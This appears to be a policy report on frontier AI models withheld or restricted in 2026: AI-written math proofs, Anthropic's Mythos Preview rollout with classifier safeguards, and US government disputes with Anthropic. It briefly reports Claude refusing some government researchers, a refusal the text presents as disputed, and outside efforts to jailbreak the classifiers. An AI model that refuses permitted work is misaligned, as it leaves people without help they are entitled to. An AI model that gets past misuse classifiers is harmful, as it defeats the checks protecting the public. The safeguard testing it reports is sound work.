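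IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the chatbot's most expensive version. Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing *Scientific American*, reports that nearly every result came from one AI agent answering one prompt. The Navier–Stokes effort, by contrast, reportedly needed a swarm of agents and millions of dollars of computing.

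Mathematicians have checked these manuscripts very unevenly. In October about 42 per cent of the main results had a version in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A Lean version is strong evidence that the theorem in the file is true, but it can't show that the theorem is new or important, and somebody still has to check that the theorem matches the one in the manuscript.

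Readers have to rely on human checking for the other 58 per cent. On 7 October, one day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Those 17 are a little over 2 per cent of the 722 papers, and some of the revisions only fixed citations. But nobody can referee that many papers in a day, so the true share with mistakes is probably higher. Mathematicians may need years to go through the rest.

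### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which for numbers *s* greater than 1 is the infinite sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/4<sup>*s*</sup> + …

Mathematicians can extend this function to nearly all complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only at points whose real part is 1/2. The locations of these zeros limit how irregularly the primes can be spread. If no zero has a real part above *θ*, the standard estimate for the number of primes below *x* is off by at most about *x*<sup>*θ*</sup>, ignoring slowly growing factors.

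One of OpenAI's October manuscripts claims that no zero has a real part above 7/8. For primes below 10<sup>80</sup>, this would limit the error to roughly 10<sup>70</sup>. The full hypothesis would limit it to roughly 10<sup>40</sup>, which is 10<sup>30</sup> times smaller.

Anthropic had also been working on the Riemann hypothesis. In August an unreleased research version of Claude raised the proven share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Anthropic wrote in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that it did not expect those techniques to lead to a full proof. But on 20 November an Anthropic mathematician, Levent Alpöge, posted a full proof that he had found with Claude. Alpöge did not say in his announcement which version he had used, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.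 Mills (2026) reported in Axios's *AI employees sound alarm* that it was an unreleased "research" version.

Alpöge guided much of the work. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogue of the hypothesis in an easier setting. Stepanov's argument uses a tool from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, and Alpöge says he found a chain of transformations to replace it. Claude then worked out how long the chain had to be. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge admits that he is not yet expert in Claude's parts of the argument and that his account of them "might make zero sense".

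Experts have checked this proof far more thoroughly than most of OpenAI's manuscripts. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib already stated it, and not an easier problem with the same name. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted every step.

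Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran his own checks and found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). So the word "claimed", which was right on 20 November, is now too weak. A mistake would have to get past several separately written programs in the same way. Still, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

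Acceptance will be slow because hardly anyone understands the proof. Alpöge published no readable paper. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first said the written version was more than 250,000 pages long, then said that number was a joke and the real length was about 60,000. Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true, but they want to know why, because they often value new methods more than the theorem itself.

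### Publishing results and withholding the system

OpenAI and Anthropic have found that they can publish what a model produces without releasing the model. This relieves some of the pressure to deploy, because the public benefits and investors can see how capable the unreleased model is. Outsiders still can't use the model to attack a computer network, and 722 manuscripts are far too few for a rival to distil it well.

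In November, Alpöge's proof came out the day after Anthropic's record stock market debut, as Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reports. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and says that a cynical reading is wrong. He may well be right about his own motives, but publishing such a proof is now an obvious way for a listed company to reassure its shareholders that a withheld model exists and is worth the money.

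Publishing does help rivals, because it shows them that a problem is within reach. Alpöge wrote that OpenAI's earlier work had shown him that the Navier–Stokes problem was going to be solved. There is no sign so far that he borrowed OpenAI's methods for the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* quotes the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating as saying that, at first glance, Alpöge's proof looked "completely different".

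Mathematics suits this option unusually well, because anyone can check a proof without the model that found it. If a secret model found a cure for a disease, doctors would need years of trials to confirm it. Even in mathematics, though, outsiders can't check OpenAI's account of how the model found the proof. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind their results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI published estimates of the computing power and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but not the prompts or the model's name. So nobody else can rerun the work to see whether one prompt and three hours are enough, which matters most for judging how capable the model is.

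The larger complaint is that researchers can't ask their own questions. OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems, so a mathematician whose problem wasn't on the list gets nothing, and one who doesn't understand a published proof can't ask the model to explain a step or find a shorter argument. Alpöge could work with Claude for months and redirect it when it went wrong, while a better mathematician at a university could not. If that continues, people who want to do the most ambitious mathematics will have to work for an AI company.

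DeepMind's database avoided most of this problem because biologists mainly wanted the shapes of known proteins, and DeepMind could work out nearly all of them in advance. No developer can do that for mathematics, where each solved problem suggests new ones. But a developer could take requests, much as DeepMind's website did for AlphaFold 3. OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each of its ten August problems, at the token prices of an older model. At that price, 10,000 questions from outside mathematicians would cost under $20 million, so computing costs would be a poor reason for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue to refuse. OpenAI would also need staff to screen the questions, and a clever user might still get a dangerous one past them.

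Mathematicians have little leverage to make OpenAI release the model. They can withhold recognition, which OpenAI evidently cares about, since it consulted the advisory group and says it will fund workshops on the results. It has also offered 100,000 researchers free use of its best released models, but not the unreleased one. In 2024 biologists could turn to Chai Discovery when DeepMind held back, but in 2026 OpenAI's closest known competitor in mathematics, Anthropic, was reportedly withholding its research model too. A second developer doesn't help outsiders much if both withhold their best systems.

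A sole developer could probably resist pressure from scientists for a long time this way, by giving them enough theorems and protein structures to keep most of them busy. This would be harder where every case is new and somebody needs an answer that day, such as in treating a patient or defending a computer network, because the developer would have to let people use the system in some form or leave them without its help.

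## Claude Mythos Preview: from restricted access to general release

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer it to the public, because the model was too good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Over the next nine weeks, banks and European officials asked for access, the White House objected to a wider rollout, and OpenAI released a model that did about as well as Mythos Preview on a difficult test of the same skills. At the end of that period, Anthropic released a successor of the same class to the public, though not for the kind of hacking that had worried it.

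### Reasons and terms

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking skill to its general ability to write code and reason. It can outdo all but the most skilled people at hacking, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Within weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

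Attackers and defenders need the same skill, since both must first find the flaw. Anthropic wanted defenders to have a head start, so it gave access to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Together they got up to $100 million of free use. After that they would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it generated, five times what Anthropic charged for its best public model in late May.

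Google was also a partner, although it trains its own frontier models. Stix and colleagues expected a leader to keep its best system away from competitors, but Anthropic, the leader in this case, gave Google access for defensive security work.

| Date in 2026 | Who had access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Eleven outside partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| 22 May | About 50 partners |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, once they met Anthropic's security requirements |
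| 9 June | The public, to Fable 5; existing users of Mythos Preview, to Mythos 5 |
| 6 October | Security teams that qualify for one of three tiers |

Anthropic reported that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Fixing them was slower. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. It had told their maintainers about 530 serious flaws, of which 75 had been fixed. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. For these projects, letting more people look for flaws would mostly have added to the backlog of unfixed ones. Companies that can repair their own code had a better case for early access.

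### Who asked for access

Banks asked for access early and publicly. JPMorgan was the only bank Anthropic had named, but by 20 April Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had confirmed that they had the model too. Sims, Azhar and Bautzer (2026), in *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*, reported that some banks without access questioned whether JPMorgan had received an advantage. Senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe knew of no European institution that had the model. Christian Sewing, the head of Deutsche Bank, said everyone was trying to get access, but he thought it right to limit access for now.

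Michael Theurer, the chief supervisor at Germany's central bank, disagreed. He said in *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (Canepa, 2026) that European authorities should officially ask Anthropic or the US government to share the technology. Banks knew about the threat, he said, but needed the model to test which of their weaknesses it would find. He worried that companies without access might come to depend on state help.

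Theurer wanted Mythos Preview because somebody might use a similar model to attack the banks, a worry that Anthropic's announcement had given every bank in the world. This defensive demand is unusual, since a company normally wants a better system to do its work faster or to keep up with a competitor. A sole developer would create the same demand in any field where its system could do harm, even among institutions that had no other use for the system. The developer could avoid this by keeping the system secret, but only if it could also prevent theft of the model weights.

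The European Union also sought access to Mythos. Its officials discussed the model at a European Parliament session on 6 May, which Anthropic declined to attend because of the "short notice", according to Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*. Within a week there were reports that OpenAI was in talks to give the European Commission access to its latest model. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes competitors positioning themselves as alternatives while Anthropic's answer was uncertain. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May to ask Anthropic for access. Days later Anthropic agreed to give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First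 EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would use the model securely (Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*).

The EU got something after a month of asking, and OpenAI's offer probably helped. If Anthropic had been a monopolist, the Commission would have wanted access at least as much, but with no other supplier to turn to, it could only have used persuasion and its power to regulate.

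Anthropic made its largest expansion on 2 June, adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Many were in fields that the original group had barely covered, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) bases admission on whether a successful attack on an organisation's code could be catastrophic. For most of the new partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This test favours a company whose software runs in a thousand hospitals over a single large bank, regardless of how much the bank complains.

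Some who asked for access were still waiting months later. In April, sources told Reuters that European banks might get access within days or weeks (*Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon*, 2026). British institutions were also supposed to get it soon, but British banks still did not have it in mid-July (Seers, *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*). Britain was also not among the 14 countries that the *Financial Times* named in connection with the June expansion, although that list was incomplete (Glenbrook, *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*). Anthropic was consulting the US government about whom to admit, so the delay may not have been its own choice.

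### Computing power as a limit

A company short of chips has a motive to say that it is holding a model back for safety. At the end of April, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to about 70 more companies, which would have brought the total to about 120. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and other officials believed that Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the administration also objected on security grounds. Anthropic told Axios that "Compute is not a constraint" (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026).

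Anthropic's later actions are better evidence than either side's account, because the officials were outsiders describing a private company's data centres, and few companies would tell customers that they are running out of capacity. Within five weeks Anthropic gave 150 organisations access, more than twice as many as the White House had objected to, and a week after that it opened a model of the same class to the public. It would be surprising if it could do this in June but could not have served 70 companies in May. However, some new capacity may have arrived in between, and the June model was less than half the price of Mythos Preview, which suggests that it was cheaper to run.

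A shortage of computing power limited the June release. Companies that paid by the token had full use of the new model from the first day. Subscribers, who pay a flat monthly fee, got it for two weeks and would then have to buy credits. Anthropic said it would restore the model to subscriptions when it had enough capacity.

So a chip shortage explains why subscribers had to share a limited supply in June, but it is a weak explanation for why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. A sole developer would face a larger shortage because it would have every customer in the market. It could open its system to everyone and still exclude most people by charging a high price.

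### How quickly OpenAI caught up

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

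OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In the UK AI Security Institute's first results, on 30 April, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step cyberattack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. Willison (2026) pointed out the same day that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos but already generally available. In May, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

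With only ten attempts each, scores of 3 and 6 don't reliably show which model is better. Two models with the same true success rate of 45 per cent would score three or more apart about a quarter of the time. The newer Mythos Preview also finished 3 of 10 attempts at a second simulation that no model had completed before, which is further evidence that it was ahead. Anthropic therefore probably kept some lead into May, though a much smaller one than it had seemed to have in early April.

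The simulation is also easier than attacking a real, careful company because it has no human defenders and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly protected networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Anthropic's lead was about 16 days, measured from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic had its model for longer than that, because some partners had used it for several weeks before the announcement. But OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 for some time before selling it, so the actual lead may not have been much longer than 16 days. On 2 June Anthropic predicted that "many other AI companies" would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. That is a sensible forecast of when these capabilities will become common, but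 OpenAI had already ended Anthropic's monopoly in April.

OpenAI could catch up with Mythos Preview without copying it. The institute sees hacking skill as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working without supervision, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Any company that makes its models better at ordinary programming should therefore expect them to get better at hacking too. It can't easily sell one skill without the other, so it has to train a single model and then restrict some of what that model can do.

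### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic took this approach on 9 June, when it launched one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for selected users. A US government order later took both offline temporarily.

Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5 for signs of misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When a classifier detects a request in one of these areas, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions in Anthropic's early data. In the other sessions, the public got practically the same performance as from Mythos 5.

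The partners in Project Glasswing could move to Mythos 5, which has the cybersecurity barriers lifted. Anthropic also planned to give a small number of life scientists a version without the biology and chemistry barriers. Both models cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the classifiers on almost any request, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. The UK institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks nobody can rule out such tricks completely, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough to find that it can catch attackers first. To help catch them, it keeps all traffic to the two models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers.

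On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it and, as far as it knew, all other developers had "yet to develop" the safeguards needed for a general release. On 9 June it called its safeguards "robust enough". It is very unlikely to have developed them in that week, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8* (2026) reported that on 28 May Anthropic had already promised customers a model of this class "in the coming weeks". The 2 June post said the challenge was to make safeguards both strong and precise, but Anthropic settled for strong ones that it admitted would catch harmless requests. It also sent most questions about biology and chemistry to the older model, because it wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could.

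A programmer or a financial analyst therefore got nearly everything the new model could do. A biologist studying an ordinary protein often got Opus 4.8 instead, and so did a bank trying to search its own code for weaknesses. Theurer's complaint would also have applied to Fable 5, because the public release left out what he was asking for.

### Planned release or forced release

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) emphasised how quickly Anthropic went from judging that no safeguards were sufficient to releasing a public version. This could mean the company gave in to demand or had always planned to release the model in stages.

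Anthropic described the stages of release before there was much demand for wider access. On 7 April it announced that the "eventual goal" was for users to deploy models of this class safely at scale. It would first introduce new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model, where it could improve them. It also promised a programme for security professionals whose legitimate work the safeguards would block, which was running by 22 May. The model released in June was a successor to Mythos Preview, so the release was technically consistent with Anthropic's statement that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available.

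The announcement gave no date, however, and "eventual" suggests a wait of more than nine weeks. Anthropic also launched Fable 5 before it had enough computing power to keep the model in its subscriptions, and before its classifiers could distinguish most harmless biology questions from dangerous ones. A company with no reason to hurry would probably have solved at least one of these problems first.

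Requests for access to Mythos Preview don't explain the hurry well. Banks and European officials wanted its hacking skills, which Anthropic kept restricted. Their requests may have influenced who joined Project Glasswing, and ENISA very likely benefited from the EU's persistence. But the US government's wishes mattered most, and in April it had wanted fewer users.

Competition explains the timing better. OpenAI had been selling GPT-5.5 since late April, while Anthropic had a model that was better for programming and office work but that most of its customers could not buy. Each week it waited, it risked losing some of them to OpenAI. Withholding the model also protected the public less once a rival model with similar capabilities was on the market. Anthropic could therefore have hurried for commercial reasons, safety reasons or both, and its public statements would look much the same.

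Most likely, Anthropic planned the order of the steps and took them faster because of competition. If so, a sole developer with the same plan would probably take longer and use the extra months to make its classifiers more precise.

### Restriction by field

OpenAI was also restricting models by field that spring. On 14 April it announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests and can, for example, look for weaknesses in software without seeing the source code. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited it to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers, who had to pass the highest of several levels of identity checks. On 7 May OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a similar version of the newer model, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). OpenAI also restricted access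 to GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model from April.

In April, Anthropic kept a general-purpose model from the public because of what it could do in one field, while OpenAI sold its general model and checked the identity of people who wanted to use its more sensitive skills. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI's approach as a shift from limiting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. This approach gives up much less revenue, since only a small share of customers want to look for flaws in software. By June, Anthropic had adopted a similar approach.

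This weakens the strong version of the pressure claim, that a developer would have to deploy in every field. Both companies sold to nearly every field but withheld the most dangerous skills in one or two. Neither seems to have lost much business, because they refused few customers and most of what they sold was unaffected. A sole developer could set similar limits and would find them easier to maintain, since no competitor would be offering the withheld skills.

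Its list of trusted users would probably keep growing, though. In April, OpenAI was already planning to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). Anthropic expanded access from about 50 organisations to about 200 in eight weeks, and in October it opened its most capable models to any security team that qualified for one of its three tiers. It has said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. A developer can get to know 50 partners well, but with hundreds of thousands it would have to rely on routine identity checks, and an attacker would need to fool only one check.

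## How the US government both sought and restricted frontier models in 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to punish Anthropic for limiting what the military could do with Claude. In June the government ordered the company to keep its newest models away from foreigners. The government wanted to use frontier models more freely itself while restricting their use by others. A sole developer would probably face stronger versions of both demands, since the government couldn't buy an equal system elsewhere and would badly want to keep this one from other countries.

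### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military's version had fewer restrictions than the commercial one, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a person making the decision.

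In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon demanded the right to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A superhuman system might aim a weapon more reliably than a soldier, which could remove the first objection. It would strengthen the second, because it would also be far better at watching a whole population.

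Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The dispute was therefore mostly about who should decide, since officials didn't want a supplier to have a veto and Anthropic was unwilling to depend on the government's reading of the law.

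Anthropic would have had trouble enforcing a veto anyway, because its limits on the military's use of Claude were only clauses in a contract. Once the military had a copy of the model on its own systems, Anthropic could not see the prompts, change the model or switch it off.

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary), told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable". But he said he had many other vendors to choose from, and gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat implied that the government could not do without Claude,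 even though the first implied that it was too dangerous to use.

Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. The next morning Hegseth's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei to say he thought they were "very close" on the draft contract.

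OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI published principles under which its contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. On paper, these are nearly the limits Anthropic had insisted on, though the details may differ. Amodei had dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. If the terms are as similar as they look, the Pentagon could accept the limits and objected more to how Anthropic defended them.

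### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In August the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for publicly criticising it. She found that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic. The law she examined covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic was an adversary.

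The federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the other designation (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act refers to "any person" rather than an adversary, and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* describes this difference as central to the ruling. The majority concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

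The majority relied on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer some researchers at a government agency, and the Pentagon said Anthropic had objected to a planned operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges thought it reasonable to fear that a model might refuse to cooperate during a battle, whatever its developer intended. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice.

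Both incidents look like weaker evidence in the California record. The agency had been using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon, before the designation, that he had no objection to the operation. But the majority's broader worry doesn't depend on these incidents. At the May hearing, one of the judges called AI "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*), a description that applies equally to the models the Pentagon bought instead.

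On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse thought the court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its own contracts, but Lin's injunction blocks the wider measures.

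Anthropic told the court in Washington that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But in November it went public at a value of almost $2 trillion, a figure that Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) takes from a CNBC interview with Michael. The Pentagon was a small customer for a company that size. So a developer with enough other buyers can refuse a government two uses of its models and keep growing, at least when the courts restrain the harshest penalties.

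### Asking for Mythos during the ban

The government began to make exceptions within two months. In mid-April, White House officials were discussing how to deploy Mythos Preview in federal agencies (Axios, *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026). On 19 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources in reporting that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already using the model. The NSA is a Pentagon agency that spies on foreign communications and protects government networks. It did not comment, and Reuters could not verify the story (Reuters, *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026).

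The claim about the NSA therefore relies on anonymous sources, but the government's wider interest in Mythos is well documented. Lin's order describes Anthropic briefing senior officials and giving government partners access. The government gave her no evidence explaining why it would work so closely with a company it considered an intolerable risk. In May, Michael told CNBC that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it could find and patch weaknesses in software.

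Meanwhile the Pentagon was replacing Claude in its ordinary work. By September it was ready to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The government gave up Anthropic's products where a competitor had something similar, but it kept asking for Mythos, which no competitor could match in mid-April. If one company had the best system for every task, every department would make an exception like the one for Mythos.

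### The June orders

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on the cybersecurity risks of frontier AI. He had cancelled a signing ceremony in May because he disliked the earlier text. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said then, adding that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead (PBS).

Under the final order, officials are to develop a secret test of hacking ability and decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, and work with it to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that the order must not be read as a licensing requirement. Officials had until 1 August to design the process (Latham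 & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026)).

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic then disabled them for everyone, probably because it had no quick way to tell which users were foreign.

Officials cited national security, and had worried about such models since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. David Sacks, the White House adviser, said on a podcast that Amodei had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". A warning like that would give the government reason to treat the model as a weapon.

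Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that almost nobody in cybersecurity saw any factual basis for the order. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable 5 by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, and found no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't also pose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. The government's case was somewhat stronger than that, because British government testers had made some progress towards bypassing the classifiers that separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5. But nationality is a poor test of who will misuse a model. The order did not stop American criminals with subscriptions from using the models once they returned, and until then it shut out foreign hospitals as well as spies.

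On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline for longer. This suggests that officials were more concerned with who the users were than with what each model would agree to do, since they could check a short list of American organisations but not the general public.

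OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol the same day and, at the government's request, limited it to about 20 customers the administration had approved. OpenAI said Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking, and did not cross the company's risk threshold. It released the model publicly in July.

OpenAI accepted the delay but did not want it to become normal. Altman called extensive safety testing "not a bad idea", but said "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (TechCentral). The company also worried about keeping good tools from developers, businesses and security professionals. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, objected that officials were deciding company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight" (AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026)). Letting developers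 choose their own customers after a government test could satisfy Altman but not Trahan, who wanted Congress to set the rules.

By mid-July the government was approving the partner lists for both companies' restricted models under a programme called Gold Eagle. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) cites CNBC for this, whose two sources disputed the White House's claim that the programme was voluntary. A company that has just seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight may not feel very free to decline.

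### Powers to compel and powers to forbid

| Legal power | What the government could do with it | How far the 2026 disputes tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purchasing | Buy from another supplier | Lin's ruling leaves this freedom intact |
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Keep an adversary's products out of sensitive military systems | Lin struck down its use against Anthropic |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Exclude a supplier from Pentagon contracts, even without malice | The appeals court upheld it 2–1; a rehearing request was pending in November |
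| Defense Production Act | Possibly force a developer to supply a model | Hegseth threatened to use it |
| Export controls | Bar foreign nationals from a model | The government used them on 12 June, and Anthropic complied |
| Executive Order 14409 | Request early access and help choose the first users | Voluntary, with no licensing power |

The government has tested its powers to forbid much more than its powers to compel. Anthropic's compliance with the export order shows that the threat works, but not that a court would have upheld the order. None of these measures was a law that Congress wrote for frontier models. The legislation Amodei proposed in November would fill that gap.

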